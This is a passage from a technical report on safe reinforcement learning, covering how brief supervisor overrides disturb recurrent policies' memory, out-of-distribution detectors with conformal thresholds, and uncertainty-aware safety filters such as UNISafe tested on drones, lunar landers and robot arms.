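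Safe reinforcement learning may be especially prone to this problem. A safety limit discourages the agent from entering dangerous situations during training, so few of them appear in its data. Suau and colleagues note that safety-critical tasks restrict exploration, and suggest varying a simulator instead. Wang and colleagues still found value smearing in policies trained with DQN, which learns from stored experience, so storing experience may not solve it.

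### From changed choices to collisions

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of danger. They trained a simulated drone to reach a destination among ten other moving aircraft. Its policy used an LSTM, a gated recurrent network similar to a GRU. During a flight, a supervisor took over the steering for one or two seconds and then handed it back. In practice, the supervisor might be a remote pilot or a collision-avoidance system.

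The observations during the override were as accurate as usual, but they followed from manoeuvres that the policy had not chosen, which makes the history unfamiliar even if no single observation is. Conrad and colleagues compared each interrupted flight with an uninterrupted one with the same start and the same random traffic. In about 15% of pairs, only the interrupted drone collided after the handback. They excluded collisions within 15 steps of the handback, so these crashes did not happen simply because a supervisor left the drone in immediate danger.

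The override changes both the drone's position and its memory. To separate the two effects, Conrad and colleagues copied the memory state from the interrupted flight into the uninterrupted one, leaving the drone's position and current observation unchanged. The copied memory alone raised the collision rate by 4.6%. The displaced flight path also contributed to the harm.

They then trained simple linear models to read quantities such as position and distance from the memory, to see what it had lost. After an override, information about past quantities was among the most degraded, while information about current ones degraded less. New observations can restore a drone's estimate of where other aircraft are now, but not its record of where they were before.

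The disturbance also lasted longer in flight than on recorded data. When Conrad and colleagues fed the same recorded observations to the interrupted and uninterrupted memories, the difference between them steadily shrank, but in flight it shrank much less. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which an altered memory changes the steering, which changes the observations, which alter the memory again.

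To add this loop to the simple recurrence, suppose each unit of memory error changes the next input by $b$. The error after $n$ steps is $(a+b)^n$ instead of $a^n$. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.08$, it is 0.13 after 100 steps, thousands of times larger than without feedback. Tests on recorded episodes, like those of Wang and colleagues, leave out this feedback, so they may underestimate how long an error lasts. If the feedback is corrective, $b$ is negative and the error fades faster.

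One long override did more harm than several short ones with the same total number of steps. Four overrides of five steps each caused about 30% of missions to fail that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with 48% for a single override of 20 steps. The policy may partly repair its memory whenever it regains control.

These results matter for shields because a shield briefly overrides a policy when it replaces the policy's action. If the policy is recurrent, the shield could prevent one accident and leave the policy more likely to cause another. The glucose shield avoided this problem because its policies had no memory. However, the drone simulation is two-dimensional, and the policy was trained with collision penalties instead of a safety limit, so it is unclear how large the effect would be for a constrained policy on a real aircraft.

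### Is it better to erase the memory?

Conrad and colleagues reset the policy's memory at the handback, in case it was contaminated, and the collision rate went up. Freezing or hiding the observations during the override, so that they could not disturb the memory, did not reliably help either.

Fan and Obst (2026), in *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, measured how much resetting a sound memory can reduce performance. A simulated robot arm defends a goal in air hockey while the puck disappears from its observations for up to 400 milliseconds. At the longest blackouts, a world-model agent saved 96.0% of shots with its memory intact and 50.2% when Fan and Obst erased its memory just as the puck vanished.

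This gives a rough idea of how reliable an alarm would have to be. Suppose an alarm triggers a reset at that moment, and a contaminated memory always leads to a missed shot. If a share $p$ of alarms is correct, keeping the memory saves $0.96(1-p)$ of shots and resetting it saves 0.502, so resetting is better only if $p$ is above about 48%. If contaminated memories sometimes still lead to saves, the alarm must be more reliable than that.

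The harm from a memory reset depends on when it happens. A reset should do little harm while the puck is visible, because the agent can work out the puck's position and speed from a few new observations. In the T-Maze, no later observation can replace the cue, so after a reset that follows the first step, the agent has to guess which way to turn.

### Can forgetting or training limit the damage?

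A gentler option is to let every memory fade at a rate suited to the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Fast and Forgetful Memory* (Morad, Liwicki and colleagues, 2023) describes a model in which old inputs decay exponentially, at rates learned in training. In one task, the agent had to repeat an observation from 32 steps earlier. The memory used to choose actions learned to keep about 10% of an input after 32 steps, which leaves about 1% after 64, and an error would fade at the same rate.

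Forgetting also helped the agents learn. Across a benchmark of partially observable tasks, the model's mean score fell from 0.399 to 0.333 when Morad and colleagues removed the decay, and to 0.390 when they fixed the decay rates. They measured reward rather than recovery from bad observations, so the argument that forgetting improves safety rests mostly on the arithmetic of decay.

How the memory is updated may also matter. Fan and Obst trained small networks to imitate their air-hockey agent, some with a linear memory and some with a gated one (a GRU). Without retraining the networks, they then added random errors of about 5 millimetres to the visible puck positions. At the 400-millisecond blackout, the linear networks saved 98.5% of shots and the GRU networks 92.9%. With no blackout, the two did about equally well. This fits the idea that a gated memory can be easier to disturb, but Fan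 and Obst did not establish the cause or test errors that persist from one step to the next.

Training on disturbed histories is another remedy, with some support from the same study. One network trained only on the original agent's episodes saved 67.1% of shots, even with the puck always visible. Fan and Obst then added episodes in which the small networks played, labelled with the actions the original agent would have taken. After this training, the same design saved 98.7%. The added episodes included unusual histories produced by the networks' own mistakes. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's method of starting from another sequence's final memory state applies a similar principle to language models.

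The drone experiments suggest that training on disturbed histories is not always enough. Conrad and colleagues trained both the standard policy and their new designs with overrides, gradually raising the share of affected episodes to one half. The standard policy still had the 15% collision rate. The new designs also received a signal that the last action had been overridden, along with the action the policy had proposed, and processed both separately from the other observations. Their collision rate was between 4% and 6%. In a small test with one human operator, the failure rate among missions that would otherwise have succeeded fell from about 65% with the standard policy to between 21% and 25% with the new designs.

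This remedy needs a reliable signal that something has interfered. An aircraft's control system can provide one because it records who is steering, but a faulty sensor usually gives no such signal, so the agent would first have to detect the fault itself.

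## How do uncertainty estimates flag risky states, and how often are they right?

An agent that gets no fault signal can score how unfamiliar each step looks and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. On a simulated lunar lander, the best scores separated noisy or missing sensor readings from normal ones almost perfectly, but were less reliable at detecting readings that arrived late. An alarm is also weak evidence of danger. When researchers changed the objects that a simulated robot arm had to move, one of the best detectors raised alarms in about 75% of the harmless episodes.

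### Four ways to compute a score

The most common uncertainty score is the disagreement within an ensemble of networks. Suppose five networks each estimate the probability that an action will break a safety rule. They share a design but started from different random weights and trained on different random samples of the same data. For one action they estimate 0.10, 0.12, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.08, and for another 0.01, 0.02, 0.40, 0.03 and 0.04. Both sets average 0.10, but the second action gets a higher uncertainty score because its estimates differ more.

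Both sets of estimates average 0.10, so a filter that used only the average would treat the two actions alike. But the standard deviation is 0.014 for the first action and 0.15 for the second. The estimates for the first action all indicate a moderate risk, close to 10%. For the second, four networks estimate a risk of 4% or less and one estimates 40%.

The variance identity from the start of this report quantifies the difference. With an average violation probability of 0.10, the variance of the outcome is $0.10 \times 0.90 = 0.09$ for both actions. Differences between the networks account for 0.0002 of this for the first action and 0.0226 for the second, or 0.2% and 25%. Researchers usually treat this share as epistemic uncertainty, because networks tend to agree where they had plenty of training data and differ where they had little. This is only a tendency, since five networks with the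 same design and the same gap in their data can all be wrong in the same way.

An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation to run as one network. Monte Carlo dropout instead gets several answers from a single network. Ordinary dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training. It runs the same input through the network many times, with different units off each time, and measures the spread of the outputs. The detector UBOOD, from Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), uses this kind of uncertainty in an agent's estimates of future reward.

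The spread depends on more than the amount of training data. Suppose the output is a sum of contributions from separate units, and dropout removes each unit with 10% probability and scales up the others to keep the average output the same. If ten units contribute 0.01 each, the standard deviation of the output is about 0.011. If one unit contributes the whole 0.10, it is about 0.033. Two networks trained on the same data could therefore give the same answer with different uncertainty estimates.

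Density and distance scores need no prediction at all. A kernel density estimate places a small bump on each training observation and adds the bumps up, so the total is low wherever training observations were rare. It works badly with many readings, because the bumps then cover very little of the space. The Mahalanobis distance is simpler. It measures how far an observation $x$ lies from the training average $\mu$, taking into account how the readings usually vary together:

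$$z = (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training observations. Take two readings that each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The observation (2, 2) scores 4.2, while (2, −2) scores 80, because two readings that normally rise together have moved in opposite directions.

Either score can use the features that a network computes from a camera image instead of the raw pixels. The score then depends only on information that the features preserve, so the maze obstacle that the world model's encoder had discarded could not affect it.

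The last kind of score is the error of a learned dynamics model. A well-known version is the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which Haider, Roscher and colleagues introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023). Each network in the ensemble outputs a probability distribution over the next state, and the detector draws several samples from each. The score is the squared distance from the observed next state to the nearest sample:

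$$z_t = \min_{m,k}\ \big\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1}\big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $m$ counts the networks and $k$ the samples. Taking the minimum avoids alarms over outcomes that are merely random, as long as at least one sample came close.

Disagreement between models doesn't depend on what happens next, so it can differ sharply from dynamics error. Suppose five models predict that a lander will be 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.1 metres up at the next step, but a stuck engine leaves it at 7 metres. The variance of the predictions is only 0.004, yet even the closest is wrong by 1.9 metres. Dynamics error can therefore reveal changed physics in a familiar state. However, it is available only after the transition, whereas disagreement can score a proposed action before the agent takes it.

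### Choosing the threshold

None of these scores comes with a natural cut-off. Conformal prediction chooses one from held-out runs under normal conditions. Suppose a designer records 99 normal trajectories, keeps the highest score in each, and wants false alarms in at most 5% of new ones. The threshold is then the 95th smallest of the 99 scores. In general, for $n$ trajectories and an error rate $\alpha$, it is the score with rank

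$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

The proof starts by adding one new normal trajectory to the 99 used for calibration. If all 100 come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the 95th smallest calibration score only if it is among the five highest, which has a probability of 5%. This holds even if the score is a poor measure or the networks behind it are inaccurate.

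The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible sets of calibration trajectories. With 99 trajectories, the true rate for a particular threshold has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. With fewer than 19, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of scores, so no score can serve as the threshold. Using an uncorrected percentile also causes a larger error when the sample is small. With 20 trajectories, the correct threshold is the highest score. A designer who used the 95th percentile, the 19th smallest score, would get false alarms in up to 2 of 21 trajectories, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, uses an uncorrected percentile and therefore describes its error rate as approximate.

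The method bounds false alarms on familiar data but doesn't guarantee how much unfamiliar data the detector will catch. The detector catches 5% of faulty trajectories if a sensor fault leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, and all of them if the fault pushes every score above the threshold. The calibration data are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to determine which one applies.

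The bound on false alarms also no longer holds when normal conditions change. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour as reasons a threshold may stop fitting. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) sets thresholds using tasks a robot has practised and applies them to new tasks, where its bound holds only approximately.

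Calibrating on trajectories matters because neighbouring time steps resemble each other. Suppose a designer pools the steps of all normal flights and picks a threshold that 1% of them exceed. If alarms were independent from step to step, 99.3% of 500-step flights would contain at least one false alarm, but if the alarms were concentrated in as few flights as possible, only 1% would. The designer can therefore infer very little about the false alarm rate per flight from the rate per step. The resemblance between steps also means that 99 flights of 500 steps provide much less evidence than 49,500 independent scores would.

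Calibrating on the highest score from each flight avoids both problems, because only whole flights then have to be comparable. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses this kind of calibration to bound the probability of a false alarm at any point in a new successful run. The bound applies only to runs up to a set maximum length, so it would not cover an episode that ran well beyond the usual length.

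If normal scores rise towards the end of a run, a single threshold must be high enough for the final steps, which can make it too high for earlier ones. *Robot-WATCHDOG* and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* use thresholds that change with the time step.

### Nine faults on a lunar lander

OOD-RL-Bench, which Mittag and colleagues released in July 2026, compares eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly. Besides the noise, missing readings, delays, stuck engine and gradual drift described earlier, it includes a sudden change in the physics, a change that applies only when the main engine fires, a jump in the average and spread of the readings, and a shuffle that breaks the link between readings. The researchers trained each detector on 30 normal flights and tested it on 20 flights for each anomaly, with the anomaly starting a third of the way through each 500-step flight.

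AUROC measures ranking quality. It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows the detector with the best AUROC for each anomaly. The false-alarm column gives the share of normal steps the detector would flag if its threshold were set to flag 95% of the anomalous steps. The delay uses each detector's own threshold, and a delay of 334 steps means the detector never raised an alarm.

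| Anomaly | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Missing readings | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Shuffled readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Jump in readings | Density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| Changed physics | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Stuck engine | Density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
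| Gradual drift | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Delayed readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Physics changed for one action | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

The time-series detector compares statistics of a short window, such as its average and spread, with those of normal flights. It detected corrupted readings almost perfectly, but faults in how the lander moved were much harder to detect, and no detector did well on the last two rows. Since a user rarely knows which fault will occur, the average over all nine faults may be more useful than the best result for each one. PEDM averaged 0.874, the time-series detector 0.839, density 0.730, ensemble disagreement 0.720 and Mahalanobis distance 0.649.

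PEDM had the best average AUROC but the slowest alarms, with a mean delay of 272 steps. The alarms were slow because Mittag and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score in held-out normal data. Many faulty steps scored higher than normal steps at the same point in a flight but stayed below that threshold.

Faulty steps need to be compared with normal steps from the same point in a flight, because scores can rise as a normal flight goes on. A test that compares late faulty steps with early normal ones may therefore reward a detector for tracking elapsed time. One detector, which measures how quickly nearby trajectories separate, had an AUROC of 0.90 on such a test, but only 0.54 against normal steps from the same moments. It also scored 0.81 when the researchers labelled the later part of fault-free flights as anomalous.

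These results all come from one policy in one game, LunarLander, where the agent receives an accurate list of positions, speeds and angles. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, November 2026), by the same researchers, is a broader test of fifteen detectors in six environments, with ten policies in each. The table gives averages for the main kinds of score and for the paper's new detector, ACTI.

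| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 |
| Density | 0.715 | 60.8% | 47.2 |

ACTI trains one model to predict each transition forwards and another to predict it backwards, and compares how well they fit. The backward model added no measurable benefit, so Mittag and colleagues recommend a version without it. The gains came mostly from simpler operations, such as subtracting the normal score for each time step and averaging over the last 20 time steps. At a medium fault size, this averaging raised AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but delayed the alarm by four time steps.

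The scores are higher than in July partly because the anomalies are easier. The main comparison uses only the four anomalies that the researchers could control in every environment: noise, missing readings, a jump in the readings and a stuck actuator. Delayed readings and physics that changed for one action, the two hardest anomalies in July, remain untested in four of the six environments. ACTI scored about 0.68 on delayed readings in LunarLander, no better than PEDM did in July.

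All the detectors in the table flagged about 5% of normal steps at their own thresholds, but they differed widely in how well they separated faults from normal operation. A controlled false-alarm rate therefore does not show that a detector is good. False alarms also make the detection delays hard to interpret. A detector that flagged 5% of steps at random would raise its first alarm after about 20 steps, so some of the quick detections may be false alarms that happened to follow a fault. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) similarly warns that a detector can have a short detection time by raising an alarm immediately in every run.

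### A guaranteed detection rate?

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, by Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, appears to guarantee that a certain share of unfamiliar transitions will be caught, which conformal thresholds normally cannot do. Their detector uses five conditional variational autoencoders, networks that each compress the next state into a short code and reconstruct it, given the previous state. Reconstruction tends to be poor for transitions rare in training.

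To calibrate the detector, Prashant and colleagues collect reconstruction errors in the training environment, sort them from smallest to largest, and set the threshold at the error a chosen fraction $\delta$ of the way up the list. The detector flags a transition if all five errors reach the threshold. According to the paper, this guarantees a detection rate of $1-\delta$.

With $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is the 5th percentile of familiar errors, so a single autoencoder's error exceeds it on 95% of familiar transitions. If unfamiliar transitions tend to produce errors at least as large, the error will exceed the threshold on at least 95% of them too. The detection rate depends on this assumption, and a detector with one autoencoder would reach it by flagging almost every transition, familiar or not.

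Requiring all five errors to reach the threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers the guaranteed detection rate. If the errors were independent, all five would reach the threshold on $0.95^5$, or 77%, of familiar transitions, and the guaranteed minimum for unfamiliar ones would also fall to 77%. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate. Their experiments measure AUROC, which doesn't depend on $\delta$, so they don't test the guarantee.

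The detector ranked transitions fairly well. The table shows its average AUROC across four simulated environments, including LunarLander. DEXTER, Nasvytis and colleagues' detector, computes 794 statistics for each reading over a short window. DropConnect is a variant of dropout that switches off connections instead of units. A dash marks a test outside a detector's intended use.

| Detector | Rarely visited states | Changed physics | Disturbed actions |
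|---|---|---|---|
| Transition estimation | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| PEDM | – | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| DEXTER | – | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Dropout (UBOOD) | 0.83 | 0.56 | – |
| DropConnect | 0.63 | 0.64 | – |

Dropout recognised rarely visited states almost as well as transition estimation did, but it was close to chance when the physics changed. In one environment, a simulated four-legged robot, it scored 0.38, which is worse than chance. One would expect a score that depends on the agent's current state, and not on what happens next, to miss such changes. If gravity changes, for example, the lander may still pass through familiar states for a while.

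### Two statistics instead of 794

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, take the opposite approach and simplify the detector as far as they can. DEEDEE looks at the last ten values of each reading and computes two statistics. One is their average. The other measures how similar the latest value $x_{10}$ is to the nine before it:

$$k = s\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{9}(x_{10}-x_i)^2\Big).$$

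Aljaafari and colleagues set $s$ to 1.5, so $k$ is 1.5 when all ten values are equal. If the latest value is 1 higher than the other nine and $\sigma$ is 3, $k$ falls to 0.55. The average responds to a lasting shift, while the similarity responds to a sudden jump.

For each reading, the detector then passes the two statistics to an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random points and gives a high score to cases that end up alone after few splits. The final score is the average over all readings.

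Training DEEDEE on 45 episodes of a robot-arm task took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER, and DEEDEE was not much less accurate. When Aljaafari and colleagues added noise correlated over time to the observations, DEEDEE's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.96 in a pole-balancing task and between 0.77 and 0.87 in a reaching task. DEXTER did better in some conditions but was much less consistent, ranging from 0.60 to 0.97 on the reaching task.

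DEEDEE was weaker when the researchers disturbed the robot's actions or changed its physics. Over ten such changes to the reaching task, PEDM averaged 0.77, DEXTER 0.73 and DEEDEE 0.69. DEEDEE also needs another 100 episodes to tune $\sigma$, and it has no guarantees on either false alarms or detections.

The detector's two statistics miss some changes because of how they are calculated. Reordering the first nine values in a window changes neither statistic. The detector also scores each reading separately, so it can't detect when two readings that normally rise together move in opposite directions. The Mahalanobis distance detects this easily. A designer could use both methods, since each needs very little computation.

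### What changes when part of the state is hidden?

The amount of history a detector uses matters more in a partially observed task than in a fully observed one. Delayed readings look normal one at a time, and in the November tests on LunarLander the density and Mahalanobis scores had AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.50, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

A window of past observations did not help either. The time-series detector and DEXTER both scored 0.51. A delayed stream has the same shape as a normal one but arrives a few steps late, which changes the relation between the commands and the movements that follow them. A simple dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, reached 0.69. A useful history therefore has to include the agent's actions.

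A dynamics model can also miss a fault when it lacks relevant information. Suppose wind shifts a drone by 1 metre at every step, to the left in half of all episodes and to the right in the other half. A model that predicts the average outcome from only the current position and action predicts no shift. Its error is 1 metre at every normal step, so the alarm threshold must be above 1 metre. If a motor fault reduces the shift to 0.5 metres, the error falls to 0.5 metres and the drone looks more normal than before. A model with memory would infer the wind's direction after one step. Its error would then normally be close to zero, and an error of 0.5 metres would stand out.

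A detector can also flag a state as novel when its model only lacks context. If the wind blows to the right in only one training episode in 1,000, a detector whose model has no memory may flag every step of such an episode, even though a policy with memory might have recognised the wind immediately and handled it well.

PEDM can partly avoid the first problem because it samples several possible next states, some for each wind direction. But its minimum rule accepts either direction at every step, so it also accepts a wind that reverses mid-flight, which never happened in training.

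Ensemble disagreement has a related weakness. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) trains an ensemble of networks to predict what a self-driving car will observe next and uses their disagreement as a rough measure of uncertainty. The paper warns that hidden vehicles may cause no disagreement if the visible traffic is easy to predict. All the networks could correctly predict an empty junction at the next step while a lorry approaches behind a building.

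Giving the detector a recurrent memory would help with the wind, but it would also expose the detector to the lasting errors that affect a policy's memory. There is little direct evidence on which effect is larger. In their July paper, Mittag and colleagues list partially observed environments among those that still need testing.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

The tests so far count an alarm as correct if something has changed, even if the change is harmless. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) measures both change and harm. A simulated robot arm has to pick up a box and move it to a target. Its policy succeeded in 99 of 100 normal episodes. The researchers then made the box larger or heavier, replaced it with a sphere, placed it near the edge of the table or made it slide, and ran 100 episodes of each. They counted an episode as dangerous if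 the object fell to the floor or fell more than 10 centimetres onto the table.

For each dangerous episode, they found the last moment when an alarm could have helped by replaying the run and freezing the arm at earlier and earlier steps until the accident no longer happened. The table shows the results for PEDM, with the threshold set so that 1% of normal steps exceeded it.

| Change | AUROC | Dangerous episodes | Preventable by freezing | Alarm in time | Alarm in harmless episodes |
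|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 0.99 | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
| Heavier box | 0.78 | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere | 0.98 | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the edge | 0.77 | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
| Sliding box | 0.98 | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

PEDM had an excellent AUROC for detecting the larger box, the sphere and the sliding box, but it raised alarms in nearly every episode with these changes, harmless or not. The other two detectors in the study had the same problem. One measured the distance to the nearest training states, and the other was a recurrent network that predicted several steps ahead. Averaged over the five changes, the three detectors gave a timely alarm for 52% to 65% of accidents and raised alarms in 81% to 85% of harmless episodes.

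The rate for the sliding box understates PEDM's performance because it counts all 68 accidents, though freezing the arm could have prevented only 27 of them. Based on the published rates, PEDM raised a timely alarm for about 122 of the 151 preventable accidents (81%) across all five changes. It also raised an alarm in about 227 of the 302 harmless episodes (75%), which is only slightly less often.

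Some false alarms may come from setting the threshold per step, since a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step adds up over an episode. Setting it per trajectory would avoid this, but the threshold would be higher and would probably delay some useful alarms. On average, the arm had to freeze 10 to 20 steps before the accident, depending on the change.

The heavier box is another hidden hazard. The observations leave out its weight, so it looks exactly like a normal box until the arm touches it, and the arm may already be lifting it by the time the difference appears.

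One response is to train detectors to ignore changes that don't affect the task. *InFeR* (2025) does this for robots that navigate by camera, and tests the method partly in new places that resemble the training areas. It reports a high detection rate and relatively few false positives for its best version. Such a detector still has to learn which changes matter, and it might ignore a kind of danger that was absent from its training data.

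The opposite problem is danger without novelty, as with the bottle of rice. It also occurs in the five-network example, where all the networks estimate that the first action has a 10% chance of breaking the safety rule. A detector based on disagreement would not flag that action, even though a 10% risk may be far too high. It would flag the second action, which may well be safe, since four of the five networks put its risk at 4% or less. A filter needs both the estimated risk and the disagreement, because either one can make an action unacceptable.

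## What should an agent do once its uncertainty is high?

An agent that detects unfamiliar conditions has to act while a safe action is still available. UNISafe, a safety filter from 2025, treats situations that its world model cannot reliably predict as failures and steers the robot away from them in advance. When researchers replayed 50 failed attempts at the block game Jenga, the tower collapsed in 8% of runs with UNISafe and 82% with a similar filter that ignored uncertainty. In simulation, only about half of the reduction in failures came from more successes. The rest came from tasks that the filter's caution left unfinished.

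### Why an alarm can come too late

Stopping is the simplest response to an alarm, but it doesn't always help. In the robot-arm tests by Haider and colleagues, freezing the arm could not have prevented most of the accidents with a sliding box.

Some systems cannot stop, such as a model car, common in this research, that drives at a constant 1 metre per second and can only steer. It turns by at most 1.25 radians per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres. If it is heading for the centre of a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres, it must start turning at least 0.52 metres before the edge to miss it. If an alarm sounds at 0.4 metres, the car will hit the obstacle whichever way it steers.

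Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, identifies such states in advance. It starts with a margin $\ell(s)$ that is positive in safe states and negative in failures, such as the distance to the obstacle's edge. It then computes a safety value

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. This is the smallest margin the car will ever have if it steers as well as possible from now on. At 0.6 metres from the obstacle, the sharpest turn clears it by 0.06 metres, so the value is 0.06. At 0.4 metres, the sharpest turn still cuts 0.10 metres into the obstacle, so the value is −0.10 even though the car hasn't touched anything yet. A filter can therefore take over while the value is still positive. The same calculation provides a fallback policy, which always chooses the action that leads to the highest value.

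*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) applies this idea to hazards that are hard to express as a distance. In one task, a robot arm lifts an open bag of Skittles. If it pulls the bottom of the bag up too fast, a spill becomes unavoidable before any sweets have fallen out. The filter uses a world model and a failure classifier, like those that Kim and colleagues studied, and learns the safety value from the world model's predictions. Even a perfect solution would offer assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

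### How a world model can hide a danger

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a model car. The images never showed the car entering one of the areas it had to avoid. When the world model predicted a path into this area, the car in the predicted images suddenly jumped to a safe place. A safety value learned from such predictions would rate the path as safe.

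The predicted end state looks normal, so a detector that checks only whether that state is familiar can miss the error. UNISafe instead scores the current internal state together with the proposed action. It uses an ensemble of five or ten small networks, each of which predicts the next internal state as a bell curve with a mean and a spread. The score is the Jensen–Rényi divergence:

$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(f_k), \qquad H(f) = -\log\int f(z)^2\,dz ,$$

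where $f_k$ is the prediction of network $k$ and $H$ measures how spread out a prediction is. The first term is the total uncertainty of the combined prediction. Subtracting the average uncertainty of the individual networks leaves the part that comes from their disagreement, which Seo and colleagues treat as epistemic.

Suppose two networks predict means that are 1 apart. If each prediction has a standard deviation of 1, the two distributions overlap heavily and the score is 0.12. If each has a standard deviation of 0.1, they barely overlap and the score is 0.69. The variance of the two means is 0.25 in both cases, so it does not distinguish disagreement between confident networks from a difference that ordinary randomness could explain.

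UNISafe then adds the score to the safety margin:

$$\tilde\ell = \min\big\{\ell,\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\big\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the uncertainty threshold and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The margin becomes negative if the classifier recognises a failure or the uncertainty exceeds the threshold. Because the safety value looks ahead, the filter can intervene before the robot reaches a state from which it can no longer avoid an uncertain transition. The fallback policy learns to avoid such transitions too.

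Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction on whole trajectories. Using the highest score in each trajectory made the threshold too high in practice, so they allowed 5% or 10% of the steps in a normal trajectory to exceed it. As is usual with conformal prediction, the guarantee covers false alarms and not the robot's failure rate, which also depends on the learned safety value and fallback policy.

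### How much safer were the car and the robots?

In the first car test, the training data contained 1,000 safe trajectories and no failures. UNISafe correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. Its fallback policy kept the car safe in 96.7% of runs, compared with 93.8% when the uncertainty score was the ordinary variance of the networks' predictions, 76.9% when it was a density estimate for states and actions, and 64.0% when it was a density estimate for states alone. When the researchers raised UNISafe's threshold by 0.3, the filter detected fewer than half of the unsafe states.

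The second test used the round obstacle and compared UNISafe with LatentSafe, a filter by Nakamura and colleagues that ignores uncertainty. The training data came from 1,000 careful trajectories and 50 random ones. LatentSafe misclassified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting positions, the car stayed safe in 63% of runs with LatentSafe and 82% with UNISafe. From all starting positions, most of them easier, it stayed safe in 98% of runs with LatentSafe and 97% with UNISafe. With 500 random trajectories in the training data, the two filters classified states equally well, so the uncertainty score helped mainly where data was scarce.

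In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. An episode counted as unfinished if time ran out without a success or a failure. The table shows results from 1,000 random starting conditions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% |
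| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with ordinary variance | 54% | 18% | 28% |

For the Jenga test, Seo and colleagues trained the filters on 720 recorded trajectories of a real robot arm, including 90 failures. They then replayed the actions from 50 attempts in which the tower had collapsed and let each filter intervene. The gap between 8% and 82% is large for 50 trials, even though LatentSafe had a stricter intervention threshold. But the replays measured only whether the tower stayed up, so they don't show how often the robot could still have finished its move.

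### Does avoiding the unfamiliar make a robot useless?

A robot that treats everything new as dangerous could end up doing nothing. Seo and colleagues' block simulations can be used to test this objection directly because they ran three task policies, each with standard blocks and with blocks of varied size, weight and friction. The table shows the percentage-point change in results when UNISafe was added.

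| Task policy | Blocks | Failed | Succeeded | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in the simulator | Standard | −21 | +14 | +7 |
| Trained in the simulator | Varied | −30 | +16 | +14 |
| Imitation of safe examples | Standard | −29 | +5 | +24 |
| Imitation of safe examples | Varied | −27 | +21 | +6 |
| Trained on recorded data | Standard | −37 | +5 | +32 |
| Trained on recorded data | Varied | −59 | +36 | +23 |

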